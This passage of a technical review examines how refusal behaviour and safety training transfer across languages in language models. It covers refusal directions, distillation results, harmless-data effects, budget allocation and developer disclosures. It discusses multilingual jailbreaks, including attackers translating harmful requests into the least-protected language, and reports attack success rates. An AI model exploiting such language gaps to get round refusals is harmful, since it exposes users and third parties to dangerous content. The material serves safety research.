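| Language | Harmful prompts complied with | Silhouette score | Complied with after adding the English direction |
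|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | Not reported |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | Not reported |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The refusal direction for Belarusian was nearly the same as for English, while the one for Bashkir was almost at right angles to the English direction, with a cosine of about −0.01. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not reliably affect refusal in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik.

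The English direction still reduced compliance by about half in both languages. The model can therefore refuse many Bashkir requests when the signal is strong enough, but Bashkir prompts rarely produce that signal on their own. This again suggests that the model has trouble recognizing harm, at least in the requests it refused once the signal was stronger.

Ivanova also found signs of a shared direction at other depths in the network. She compared the languages at layer 30, but Bashkir was most similar to English at layers 35 to 40 and Tajik at layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at a single layer can therefore miss similarities at other layers.

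Poor estimation may also partly explain the missing directions. The original method discards harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, and Qwen refused only 8% of the Tajik test prompts. If few Tajik prompts passed this filter, their average would be unreliable even if a usable direction existed. Translation quality is another concern, especially in Bashkir, because Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

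Belarusian probably benefits from being closely related to Russian, which has far more text online. Tajik and Farsi speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic and seems to have gained little from its similarity to Farsi. Three languages in one model are too few to show whether script is the reason.

### Less than a tenth of the English signal

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues measured the share *ρ<sub>l</sub>* directly in four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should refuse. They also wrote local versions of these questions. The table shows *ρ<sub>l</sub>* at layer 16 as a percentage for the corrected translations.

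| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

The share is below 10% in all 12 cases except Swahili in Llama, and it is negative in six. If the simple calculation above holds, English refusal data would hardly help these models tell harmful from harmless prompts in the other 11 cases. Swahili has a negative share in the other two models, so the exception must depend on how Llama represents Swahili and not on the language alone.

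The local prompts gave almost the same results as the translated prompts, so unfamiliar cultural references do not explain the low shares. In Llama, for example, the Swahili share was 27.7% for local prompts and 27.3% for translated ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. If *ρ<sub>l</sub>* is close to zero, harmful and harmless prompts have almost the same average score along the English direction, and the AUC should be near 50%. But Aziz and colleagues found AUC values far above chance in Amharic and Swahili, in models of the same families and similar size. They used different prompts, combined ten languages to compute the direction, and chose layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Ivanova's results suggest that the choice of layer alone could matter a lot.

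The share also fails to predict how the models respond. Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase. Averaged over the models, this probability was 3.6% for prompts translated into Hausa and 0.2% for prompts translated into Swahili, although Swahili had by far the highest share in one model and Hausa's was close to zero in all of them. This is a weak test because it misses refusals that use other wording or another language.

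Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and limited to small models. The models also understood some of the languages poorly, which may be why safety training failed in Kamba. Tokenization also splits Amharic words into many fragments, which can distort the activations before any signal for refusal forms. But one model gave a fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so poor comprehension can't explain every failure.

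### English refusals with and without translations

None of these measurements shows what happens when a developer adds safety data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Who Transfers Safety?*. They trained three models on 802 English jailbreak prompts with safe answers, either alone or with translations into Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They updated less than 0.6% of each model's parameters, chosen for their role in English refusals.

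The table gives attack success rates averaged over all seven languages. Each cell shows the results on two sets of translated harmful prompts, AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

| Model | Before training | English only | English and six translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8% / 10.9% | 42.9% / 23.5% | 0.3% / 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% / 19.9% | 12.2% / 21.7% | 1.1% / 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% / 31.5% | 7.2% / 11.0% | 0.2% / 2.2% |

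Training on English safety data alone greatly improved Llama, hardly changed Qwen and made Gemma much worse. Gemma's deterioration can't be limited to English. Its rate of unsafe responses on AdvBench-x averaged 42.9% over seven languages, so even if it had answered every English prompt unsafely, the other six languages would have averaged at least 33%. Before training, those six averaged about 9%.

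The 14-language study found nearly parallel refusal directions in the same versions of Llama and Gemma, so this similarity did not predict whether English data would help. Parallel directions show that languages share a mechanism through which training in one language could affect others, but the effect also depends on how training changes that mechanism. The poor Gemma result may also come from one bad training run, since Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

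Adding the translations gave the lowest rates in every model. The translations contained the same requests as the English data, so the improvement can't come from examples of new kinds of harm. It could still come from the size of the multilingual set, which was about seven times as big as the English set. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the translations without English, so their results don't show how much the English examples contributed.

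They held out one language at a time when training Llama. Training on English and the other languages without Bengali cut the attack success rate in Bengali from 66–73% to 13–15% on the two test sets. With Bengali included, the rate was 0.6% on AdvBench-x and 6.0% on MultiJail. Data in other languages thus removed about four fifths of the unsafe answers, and Bengali data removed at least half of the rest. The exact figures are uncertain because the headings for the two test sets appear to be swapped in the held-out results, and another table gives identical results for two different models.

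The training data contained no harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues later tested the models on mathematics and general knowledge and published a few good answers to harmless requests, but they did not count how many harmless requests the models refused. The attack success rates could therefore reflect better recognition of harm in Bengali or a tendency to refuse at a lower harm score.

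## When 28,000 multilingual refusals made models less safe

Adding translations of 802 English refusals made three models much safer in seven languages. But in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a far larger multilingual training set on three models that already refused most harmful requests, and two of the three became clearly less safe.

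### Learning from o1-mini's answers

Response-based knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, using only the teacher's written answers. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-mini all 28,190 prompts in the ten-language XSafety benchmark. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on its answers, with adapters and two passes through the data.

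They tested the students on MultiJail, the ten-language prompt set from the ChatGPT experiment by Deng and colleagues. English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali were also in the training data, and the other six languages were held out. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant), and only unsafe answers count toward the ASR. o1-mini itself had an ASR of 3.1%.

The table gives the students' ASR in percent before and after training. The last column averages four or five training runs with different random seeds.

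| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | All ten, average of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 | 8.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that the ASR rose in all three students, but this holds only for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's published run had the highest ASR of its four runs, and the other three ended slightly below the starting rate. The paper gives the average of all four as 12.73%, but the four values average 12.37%. Gemma's published run was also its worst, with an increase of 16.6 points compared with an average of 14.7 across its runs.

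Llama still got worse in a way the ASR does not measure. In three of its four runs, the share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% and invalid answers rose from about 10% to 17%, as the model mostly replaced refusals with nonsense.

The averages in the table imply that Gemma's ASR in English rose from about 3% to about 17%. English was one of the training languages, so poor transfer to untrained languages does not explain the failure. In Llama's published run, the ASR fell by 2 to 3 points in Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data. The average for the three low-resource languages hardly moved, so the rate in Bengali must have risen by roughly 5 to 7 points, despite about 2,800 Bengali training examples.

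Qwen's result in the low-resource languages partly reflects how well it understood them. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. After training, fewer were invalid and more were unsafe, so it had become better at answering in Swahili without becoming more likely to refuse.

### Three explanations and the tests of them

Zhang and colleagues propose that the students learned from unsuitable answers, magnified the teacher's own weaknesses and forgot some of their earlier training.

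Many of o1-mini's answers were not plain refusals. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it wrote a careful essay that mentioned motorways and employment before condemning the regime. Zhang and colleagues call such answers boundary examples because they are safe but close to harmful material. The trained Gemma answered the same question in the same balanced tone but went on to list ideas such as nationalism and anti-Semitism. Gemma-3-12B, used as a judge, classified 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary examples and 9.7% as neither. These categories are loose, since the judge was also told to treat lists and bullet points as signs of a boundary example.

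To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the students on only the 16,115 simple refusals. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, all answers | ASR, simple refusals only | GSM8K before | GSM8K, all answers | GSM8K, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
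| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

With 43% fewer examples, every student was safer than after training on the full set, and Llama and Qwen were safer than before any training. This is good evidence that the content of the answers mattered, but it does not show that removing the boundary examples caused the improvement, because the filter also removed the 2,734 answers classified as neither, including any in which o1-mini had complied with a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues report no run on 16,115 randomly chosen answers, which would have shown whether a smaller dataset helps by itself. Some of Llama's improvement could also come from invalid answers, as in its earlier runs.

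There is little evidence that the student models magnified o1-mini's weaknesses. After training, Gemma failed on more than six times as many test prompts as o1-mini, which failed on 3.1%, so copying o1-mini's mistakes can't explain most of Gemma's failures. A direct test would have been to remove only o1-mini's unsafe answers from the training data and train the students again.

Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the most important cause. Training on a narrow task can overwrite what a model learned earlier, and all three students lost 5 to 8 points on GSM8K. However, training on the simple refusals lowered the mathematics scores about as much as training on the full set did, while making Llama and Qwen safer. A model can therefore get worse at mathematics without forgetting how to refuse.

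Further runs ruled out some technical causes. Training all of Gemma's parameters gave an ASR of 19.8%, nearly as high as with adapters. No learning rate between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ and no training length from one to five passes made the students safer overall. Larger models also became less safe, with the ASR rising from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% in Qwen3-14B. Qwen changed much less than Gemma in both size groups, so the model family seems to matter at least as much as size.

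### The same prompts without outside answers

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, also trained on XSafety prompts and obtained large improvements. Their method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and no answers written by any other model. The teacher receives a harmful prompt in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student receives only the target-language prompt and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

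They used only the English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali prompts and tested on all ten languages of MultiJail. They also trained each model with ordinary SFT on GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. Their failure rate counts both unsafe and invalid answers. The last column gives Llama-3's score on MMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages.

| Training | Llama-3-8B failures | Qwen3-8B failures | Llama-2-7B failures | Llama-3-8B, MMMLU |
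|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 21.7% | 22.0% | 48.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's answers | 8.5% | 17.1% | 26.0% | 17.7 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 48.2 |

Self-distillation worked well even in some languages outside the training data. Llama-3's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen3's remained at 67.6%, but only 6.7% of its Swahili answers were unsafe, and the other failures were invalid answers. Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 re-score the answers on a second benchmark, and both sets of scores also showed large improvements.

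SFT on GPT-4o's answers also made Llama-3 and Qwen3 safer, although the same two models gained nothing or got worse with o1-mini's answers. Training on another model's answers therefore doesn't always make a model less safe. The side effects were severe in Llama-3, whose MMMLU score fell below the 25 points expected from guessing among four options. In Llama-2, SFT raised the failure rate.

The difference in scoring does not explain the contrast. If invalid answers count as failures, Llama-3's failure rate before training is 22.7% in the o1-mini experiment, close to the 21.2% that Qin and colleagues measured. After training on o1-mini's answers, the model fails on 20.8% of prompts in the published run and on 28% to 29% in the other three runs. After SFT on GPT-4o's answers, it fails on 8.5%.

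The instructions to the teacher model are a more likely cause. Qin and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse unsafe requests politely and explain why, whereas Zhang and colleagues used o1-mini's default answers. The GPT-4o data probably contained fewer essays on sensitive subjects and more clear refusals, as did the filtered set that made Llama-3 and Qwen3 safer.

Qin and colleagues also trained on four languages instead of ten, updated every parameter and searched for the best learning rate up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the main rate in the o1-mini experiment. Zhang and colleagues had tried similar settings without success, but they published the result of full-parameter training only for Gemma-2-2B. Qin and colleagues did not test that model, so their study has no result to compare with the largest failure in Zhang and colleagues' study.

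A more closely matched comparison on Qwen3-8B suggests that the form of supervision matters more than its source. Qin and colleagues kept the prompts and number of training steps the same but replaced the teacher copy with the larger Qwen3-32B, which scored text the student had written. The failure rate fell to 12.1%, nearly as low as the 10.0% from self-distillation. An outside teacher can evidently work well when it scores the student's own text instead of supplying finished answers to imitate.

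Conversely, using the model as its own teacher did not prevent damage when the teacher copy received a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the reasoning instruction. Llama-3's failure rate then fell only to 11.6%, and its MMMLU score dropped to 18.6. Training may do the least harm when its targets are close to what the model would have written anyway, but neither study tested this directly.

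### What harmless data does to safety

Both studies compare a model before and after training on safety data. The changes they measure may not all come from the safety data, because further training on any data can disrupt a model's earlier safety training.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* measures this effect with 1,000 harmless examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them in English and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers trained six small models on one language at a time, with three random seeds each, and tested them on 440 harmful prompts in both English and the training language.

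Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after one pass through the Portuguese data. Training on the English data hardly changed its behavior in English, so a developer who trained and tested only in English would not have noticed a problem.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful English prompts that the smallest models complied with. In cells with two values, the first comes from a gentler training setting and the second from the study's main setting, which gave the adapters four times as much weight.

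| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 44.1 / 65.5 | 36.8 / 72.0 | 44.8 / 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 35.0 / 38.4 | 42.1 / 49.5 | 43.0 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 66.8 / 69.8 | 68.6 / 72.5 | 46.0 / 36.5 |

The same harmless content made two models more compliant and one less compliant. Qwen3-0.6B also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so it may simply have deteriorated.

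In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, harmful compliance in the training language rose more for languages with more online text (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). General ability, measured by a short knowledge test, correlated positively with harmful compliance in some models and negatively in others.

These results make it plausible that something other than o1-mini's answers caused part of Gemma-2-2B's deterioration. The learning rate multiplied by the weight of the adapters was 4 × 10⁻⁴ in both the o1-mini experiment and the main setting of the harmless-data study. This product roughly measures how strongly each training step changes the model. Zhang and colleagues also trained on 28 times as many examples and went through them twice.

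A developer can separate the two effects by training another copy of the model on the same number of harmless examples, in the same languages and with the same settings:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{safety}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{start}} = \left(\text{ASR}_{\text{harmless}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{start}}\right) + \left(\text{ASR}_{\text{safety}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{harmless}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the effect of further training, and the second is the effect of the safety data. Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. If training on 28,000 harmless examples had raised it to 30%, o1-mini's answers would have made the increase about 8 points smaller. If harmless examples had left it at 5%, those answers would have caused the entire 16.6-point increase.

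The correction can also make safety data look worse. In a smaller test with English and Hindi data, harmless training made Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters comply with harmful requests less often. If that also holds on MultiJail, o1-mini's answers harmed Qwen3-8B more than the model's 3-point increase suggests.

Yoon and colleagues used such a control for Qwen3-8B, but neither distillation study includes one. The control is imperfect because harmless examples with helpful answers may both disturb a model's earlier training and teach it to comply. Varying the number of harmless examples would help show how much each effect contributes.

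### No fixed number of examples per language

RefusEU and XSafety provide nearly the same number of examples per language. Training on RefusEU's balanced mixture removed almost all unsafe answers from the 70B model, while training on o1-mini's answers to XSafety quadrupled the ASR of Gemma-2-2B. The 70B model started without refusals and had a great deal of room to improve, whereas Gemma already refused most harmful requests, so its safety could fall much further. The studies also used different training methods and kinds of answers.

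The source of the answers matters even when the model being trained and the prompts stay the same. On their second benchmark, Qin and colleagues found that SFT on GPT-4o's answers lowered Qwen3-8B's failure rate by 3.1 points, while SFT on answers Qwen3-32B generated under the same instructions lowered it by only 0.6 points.

So a rule such as "500 refusals per language" can't carry over from one model to another, because adding refusals can make one model safer and another less safe. Large multilingual training sets can still work, as RefusEU's balanced mixture did in the 70B model. But a developer has to find the useful number for each combination of model, source of answers and training method, and should measure the effect against a copy of the model trained on harmless data. The number may also differ by language for the same model, since the harmless data alone shifted compliance by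 different amounts in Portuguese and Hindi.

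## Dividing a safety data budget among languages

Even a developer who knows how a model responds to safety data has to decide how much to buy in each language. A simple calculation shows which quantities matter and how much difference a bad division can make. No published study appears to have measured all of these quantities for any model, so the examples below use invented numbers.

### The rule for the best division

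Suppose that a developer buys *n<sub>k</sub>* safety examples in language *k* at a price of *c<sub>k</sub>* each. Let *t<sub>kl</sub>* be the value of one of these examples in language *l*, compared with an example written in *l* itself, so that *t<sub>ll</sub>* = 1. If an English refusal helps Hausa speakers a fifth as much as a Hausa refusal does, the transfer from English to Hausa is 0.2. The effective dose in language *l* adds up the contributions of all the training languages:

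$$d_l = \sum_k t_{kl}\, n_k.$$

The calculation assumes that the harm rate, here the ASR, falls quickly at first and then levels off:

$$h_l = f_l + (h_{0,l} - f_l)\, e^{-d_l/s_l}.$$

The starting rate is *h*<sub>0,l</sub>. Safety data can't lower the rate below the floor *f<sub>l</sub>*, for instance because the model understands too little of the language. Every *s<sub>l</sub>* effective examples remove about 63% of the remaining difference between the rate and the floor.

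The developer gives each language a weight *w<sub>l</sub>* and wants the lowest weighted sum of harm rates that a budget *B* can buy:

$$\min_{n_k \ge 0}\ \sum_l w_l h_l \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k \le B.$$

One more example in language *k* raises the effective dose in every language *l* by *t<sub>kl</sub>*, and each unit of dose lowers *h<sub>l</sub>* by (*h<sub>l</sub>* − *f<sub>l</sub>*)/*s<sub>l</sub>*. The reduction in weighted harm per unit of money is therefore

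$$V_k = \frac{1}{c_k}\sum_l w_l\, t_{kl}\, \frac{h_l - f_l}{s_l}.$$

If *V* is higher for Hausa than for French, moving a dollar from French to Hausa reduces total harm. The developer should keep moving money until *V* is equal across all funded languages and no higher in the unfunded ones. Because the weighted sum is convex in the *n<sub>k</sub>*, no other division can do better.

The value of adding a safety example in a language depends on how far additional data can lower that language's harm rate, not on how high the rate is. A language with a harm rate of 42% is a poor choice for more examples if data cannot bring the rate below 40%.

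The calculation assumes that more data never makes a model less safe, but training on o1-mini's answers made Gemma-2-2B less safe. It also ignores over-refusal. To account for that, a developer would have to add a penalty for refusing harmless requests and buy harmless examples as well.

### An invented example with three languages

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 examples, which cost the same in every language. The developer cares equally about English, another language that the model knows well (the strong language), and one that it barely knows (the weak language). All three start with a harm rate of 60% and have *s* = 500. The floors are 1% for English, 2% for the strong language and 20% for the weak language. Transfer is 0.5 between English and the strong language, and 0.1 between the weak language and either of the others.

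The table shows the resulting harm rates in percent. The last two columns show how many percentage points 100 more examples would take off the mean harm rate if they all helped as much as the first.

| Invented division (English / strong / weak) | English | Strong | Weak | Mean | 100 more in English | 100 more in weak language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 42.0 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
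| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 23.6 | 10.5 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 700 / 700 / 1,600 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 21.2 | 11.5 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Using only English data leaves the weak language with an effective dose of 300. English is already almost at its floor, so another example in the weak language does about six times as much good as another English one. With 1,600 examples in the weak language, another English example does more good, because the weak language is close to its own floor while English and the strong language still have several points of harm that data could remove.

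The best division is 1,000 / 983 / 1,017, almost exactly equal thirds. The split is this even because several effects happen to cancel out. Data in the other languages helps the weak language little, which is a reason to buy more weak-language data. But data can remove only 40 points of harm in the weak language, compared with 58 or 59 in the others, and each English or strong-language example substantially helps two languages.

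With a different budget, the effects no longer cancel out. Below about 575 examples, the weak language should get none, because harm is still high in every language and an example that helps two languages reduces it more than an example that helps one. The weak language should get 18% of a budget of 1,000 examples and 41% of a budget of 30,000. A small pilot and a large training run can therefore need very different mixtures, even for the same model.

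### Costs, floors and transfer

Examples in a weak language usually cost more. If each one costs four times as much as an English example, the best division of the same budget is about 1,151 / 1,134 / 179, with a mean harm rate of 14.8%. If the budget were used to buy equal numbers, it would cover only 500 examples per language, and the mean would be 19.6%, worse than the 16.0% from English alone. Spending the same amount of money on each language would give 14.9%, close to the best result.

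A weak language should get some safety data even if its floor is fairly high. With equal costs, raising the floor from 20% to 50% lowers the language's best share from 1,017 examples to about 570. The best share falls to zero only when the floor exceeds about 58%, where safety training can remove less than two points of harm. Above that level, the developer would do better to spend the money on ordinary text in that language, if training on more of it lowers the floor.

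Transfer matters most for the choice between English-only and multilingual data. If English data did nothing for the weak language, English-only training would leave a mean harm rate of 22.0%. If all three languages had a transfer of 0.5 to each other, English-only training would leave a mean of 9.3%, compared with 8.6% for an equal split among the languages, and few developers would pay for translations to reduce harm by 0.7 points. Measured transfer varies more widely than in these two cases. In the 8B RefusEU model, English data protected Latvian speakers better than Latvian data did, which corresponds to a transfer above 1, while in Llama 2, English data had almost no effect on the low-resource languages.

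### Translated and handwritten examples

A developer can also choose between cheap and expensive examples within one language. In *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning* (2022), Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat worked out this choice for question answering. They trained mBERT, an older multilingual model, on 3,080 combinations of English data, machine-translated data and data written by people in one of eight target languages. They then fitted a formula for performance with *T* translated and *M* handwritten examples:

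$$\Pi = a_0 + a_t T^{\alpha_t} + a_m M^{\alpha_m}.$$

The exponents are between 0 and 1, so each kind of data has diminishing returns. As above, the best combination is the one where the last dollar spent on either kind of data buys the same improvement. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation across combinations that the researchers held back for testing.

For Swahili, a developer should buy about three times as many handwritten examples as translated ones, even if a handwritten example costs ten times as much. If it costs a hundred times as much, the developer should instead buy about twelve translated examples for each handwritten one. For Telugu, translations hardly helped when used with the full set of English data.

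Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the cheapest way to reach a given performance always includes some handwritten data, unless translation is free. This follows partly from their formula, whose exponent below 1 makes the benefit of the first handwritten example infinitely large, so buying at least a few is always worthwhile. The exponential curve used above has a finite slope at zero, so the best division of the budget can give some languages nothing.

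Whether every language should get at least a few examples therefore depends on how much the first few help. In the PaLM 2 experiment, about 40 non-English examples clearly improved ordinary answers, which suggests that the early gains are large, but nobody has measured them for refusals.

Price per example is also misleading if quality differs. In the Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, a filtered set did at least as well as an unfiltered set five times its size. Filtering would therefore have been worth paying for even if each remaining example had cost almost five times as much.

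### Four common rules

Developers who have not measured transfer or floors need a simpler rule. They can train on English only, use the same number of examples in every language, or divide the data in proportion to the number of users. A fourth rule, temperature sampling, is common in multilingual pre-training. If language *l* has a share *q<sub>l</sub>* of the users, or of the available text, its share of the training data is

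$$p_l = \frac{q_l^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature *τ* of 1 gives proportional shares, and a very high temperature gives nearly equal ones. Values in between give small languages more than their proportional share but less than English gets.

The next table applies these rules to the invented example with equal costs, assuming 60% of users write in English, 30% in the strong language and 10% in the weak one. The last two rows show the best divisions for two goals.

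| Rule | Examples (English / strong / weak) | Harm in weak language | Mean, languages count equally | Mean, users count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 3,000 / 0 / 0 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 6.3% |
| Proportional to users | 1,800 / 900 / 300 | 32.8% | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| Temperature sampling, *τ* = 2 | 1,418 / 1,003 / 579 | 27.7% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 23.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
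| Lowest mean over users | 1,580 / 870 / 550 | 28.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Lowest rate in the worst language | 190 / 226 / 2,584 | 20.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |

When all users count equally, the average results of the four common rules differ by little more than one percentage point, but their results for speakers of the weak language differ by 18 points. A developer who looks only at the average could easily miss the 18-point difference.

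The division that best serves the average user gives the weak language 18% of the data, rather than the 10% that would match its share of users, because English approaches its floor long before the data budget is used up. Temperature sampling comes very close to this result, but a different temperature might work better for other transfer values.

Most of the multilingual experiments described earlier, including RefusEU's balanced mixture and the ten-language training of Llama 2, used equal numbers of examples for each language. This makes it easy to compare languages, but it is not evidence that equal numbers work best.

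### Average users and the worst-served language

The argument for weighting by users is that every harmful answer should count the same. If people send similar requests in every language, the expected number of harmful answers is proportional to the number of users times the harm rate. Lowering the rate by one percentage point in a language with 100 million users then prevents 100 times as many harmful answers as the same improvement in a language with 1 million.

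This argument works best when the person at risk is the user. Someone who asks about suicide in Hausa will usually be a Hausa speaker, so the number of Hausa speakers is a reasonable guide to how much a failure in Hausa matters.

Weighting languages by how many people use them works less well for information that endangers other people. Anyone who wants bomb-making instructions can translate the request into the language with the weakest protection, so that language's weight should depend on the number of potential attackers worldwide. If attackers can easily find the weakest language, the highest harm rate in any language matters more than the average across languages.

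*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a reason to discount this threat. Meta's testers could get harmful answers in low-resource languages, but the answers were often too poor to be of much use to an attacker. This may be less true of newer models, which can handle more of these languages, and GPT-4 could already help with some harmful requests in them.

Fairness is another reason to protect the worst-served language. Weighting languages by number of users can leave the same small communities with the weakest protection in every new model, because each developer makes the same calculation.

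Taken literally, however, minimizing the highest harm rate gives an absurd result in the invented example. It puts 2,584 of the 3,000 examples into the weak language. Compared with an equal split, this lowers the weak language's harm rate from 23.6% to 20.2% but raises the English rate from 3.4% to 20.2%. The floor causes this, because the rule keeps adding data in the weak language even when more data barely lowers its harm rate.

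One way to avoid the problem is to equalize the harm above each language's floor. This gives a division of about 941 / 924 / 1,135, with every language 2.8 points above its floor and a mean of 10.5%. But a developer could make a language look well served by overestimating its floor.

A maximum rate is easier to check. If no language may exceed 25%, the best division for the average user is about 1,444 / 734 / 822. The user-weighted mean rises only from 5.1% to 5.3%, while the rate in the weak language falls from 28.1% to 25.0%. No division would meet a limit below 20%, so the developer would have to improve the model's ability in the weak language or not offer the model in it.

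### What developers disclose

Developers have published some details of their training mixtures, but Meta, the Apertus team and Cohere do not appear to have published how many safety examples they used in each language.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes experiments in which safety learned in English did not readily transfer to other languages. Some languages benefited from data in other languages, while some needed more of their own. Meta therefore added harmful prompts and borderline ones (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) in several rounds, monitoring both unsafe answers and needless refusals. This is close to the rule derived above, but Meta searched for the language where more data would help most instead of calculating it.

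Meta also found that its 8B models needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70B models to reach similar safety, so a mixture that works in a large model may contain too little safety data for a small one. The report breaks down the multilingual fine-tuning data by source but not by language. Only 2.4% was human annotations, and 34.6% was translated reasoning data. Meta otherwise tried to avoid machine translation because it can sound unnatural and carry over cultural bias. The data covered German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, but none of the African languages with the largest safety gaps in recent tests.

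The Apertus developers disclose much more. In *Apertus* (2025), they list every source in a fine-tuning mixture of about 4.2 million examples:

| Part of the mixture | Examples | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| General multilingual data | 1,432,107 | 34.2% |
| Regional data, including Wikipedia questions in many languages | 943,427 | 22.5% |
| Romansh, within the regional data | 46,170 | 1.1% |
| African languages, within the regional data | 7,339 | 0.2% |
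| Sources that appear to be about safety or refusal | At most 57,827 | 1.4% |

The last row adds up a refusal dataset called CoCoNot (10,793 examples), a combined chat and safety set (46,808) and 226 questions and answers about a Swiss charter of AI principles. The number of safety examples is probably lower than this total, because the combined set also includes ordinary chat. The list does not show which languages these examples are in.

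After this stage, the developers trained the model on about 453,000 more prompts, using automatic scores for its answers. A separate judge model scored answers to 72,698 controversial prompts against the Swiss charter, which includes an article on preventing harm. Some of these prompts came from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection.

The Apertus mixture follows none of the four simple rules. Romansh has about 60,000 speakers but received more than six times as many examples as the dedicated African-language set contains in total. Supporting a national language is a reasonable goal for a Swiss public project. The examples are ordinary instructions, however, and a large multilingual share does not by itself mean that a model has learned to refuse in those languages. In the 2026 tests, the older Apertus models had some of the widest safety gaps, although more than half of their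 fine-tuning data came from the multilingual and regional categories.

The best clue to how Cohere divides safety data among languages comes from an experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, which used roughly equal numbers of safety examples in its six languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues list multilingual safety tuning among the improvements in Aya Expanse over Aya 23 and trace it to that experiment, but Cohere may have divided the data differently in the released model.

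### Training one language after another

The calculation above assumes that the order of the examples does not matter. This is reasonable if the developer mixes all the languages, but some developers may add languages one at a time, as data or money becomes available. Later training can then overwrite some of what the model learned earlier.

*MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied targeted latent adversarial training to Llama-2-7b-chat in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic. This method alters the model's internal activations to push it toward a harmful answer while training it to refuse anyway. After the adversarial training in each language, the model trained on ordinary chat data, in either that language or English, to preserve its general abilities. The study held out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese.

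The table shows average attack success rates in percent, calculated from the results for each language.

| Training | English | Six training languages | Three held-out languages | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
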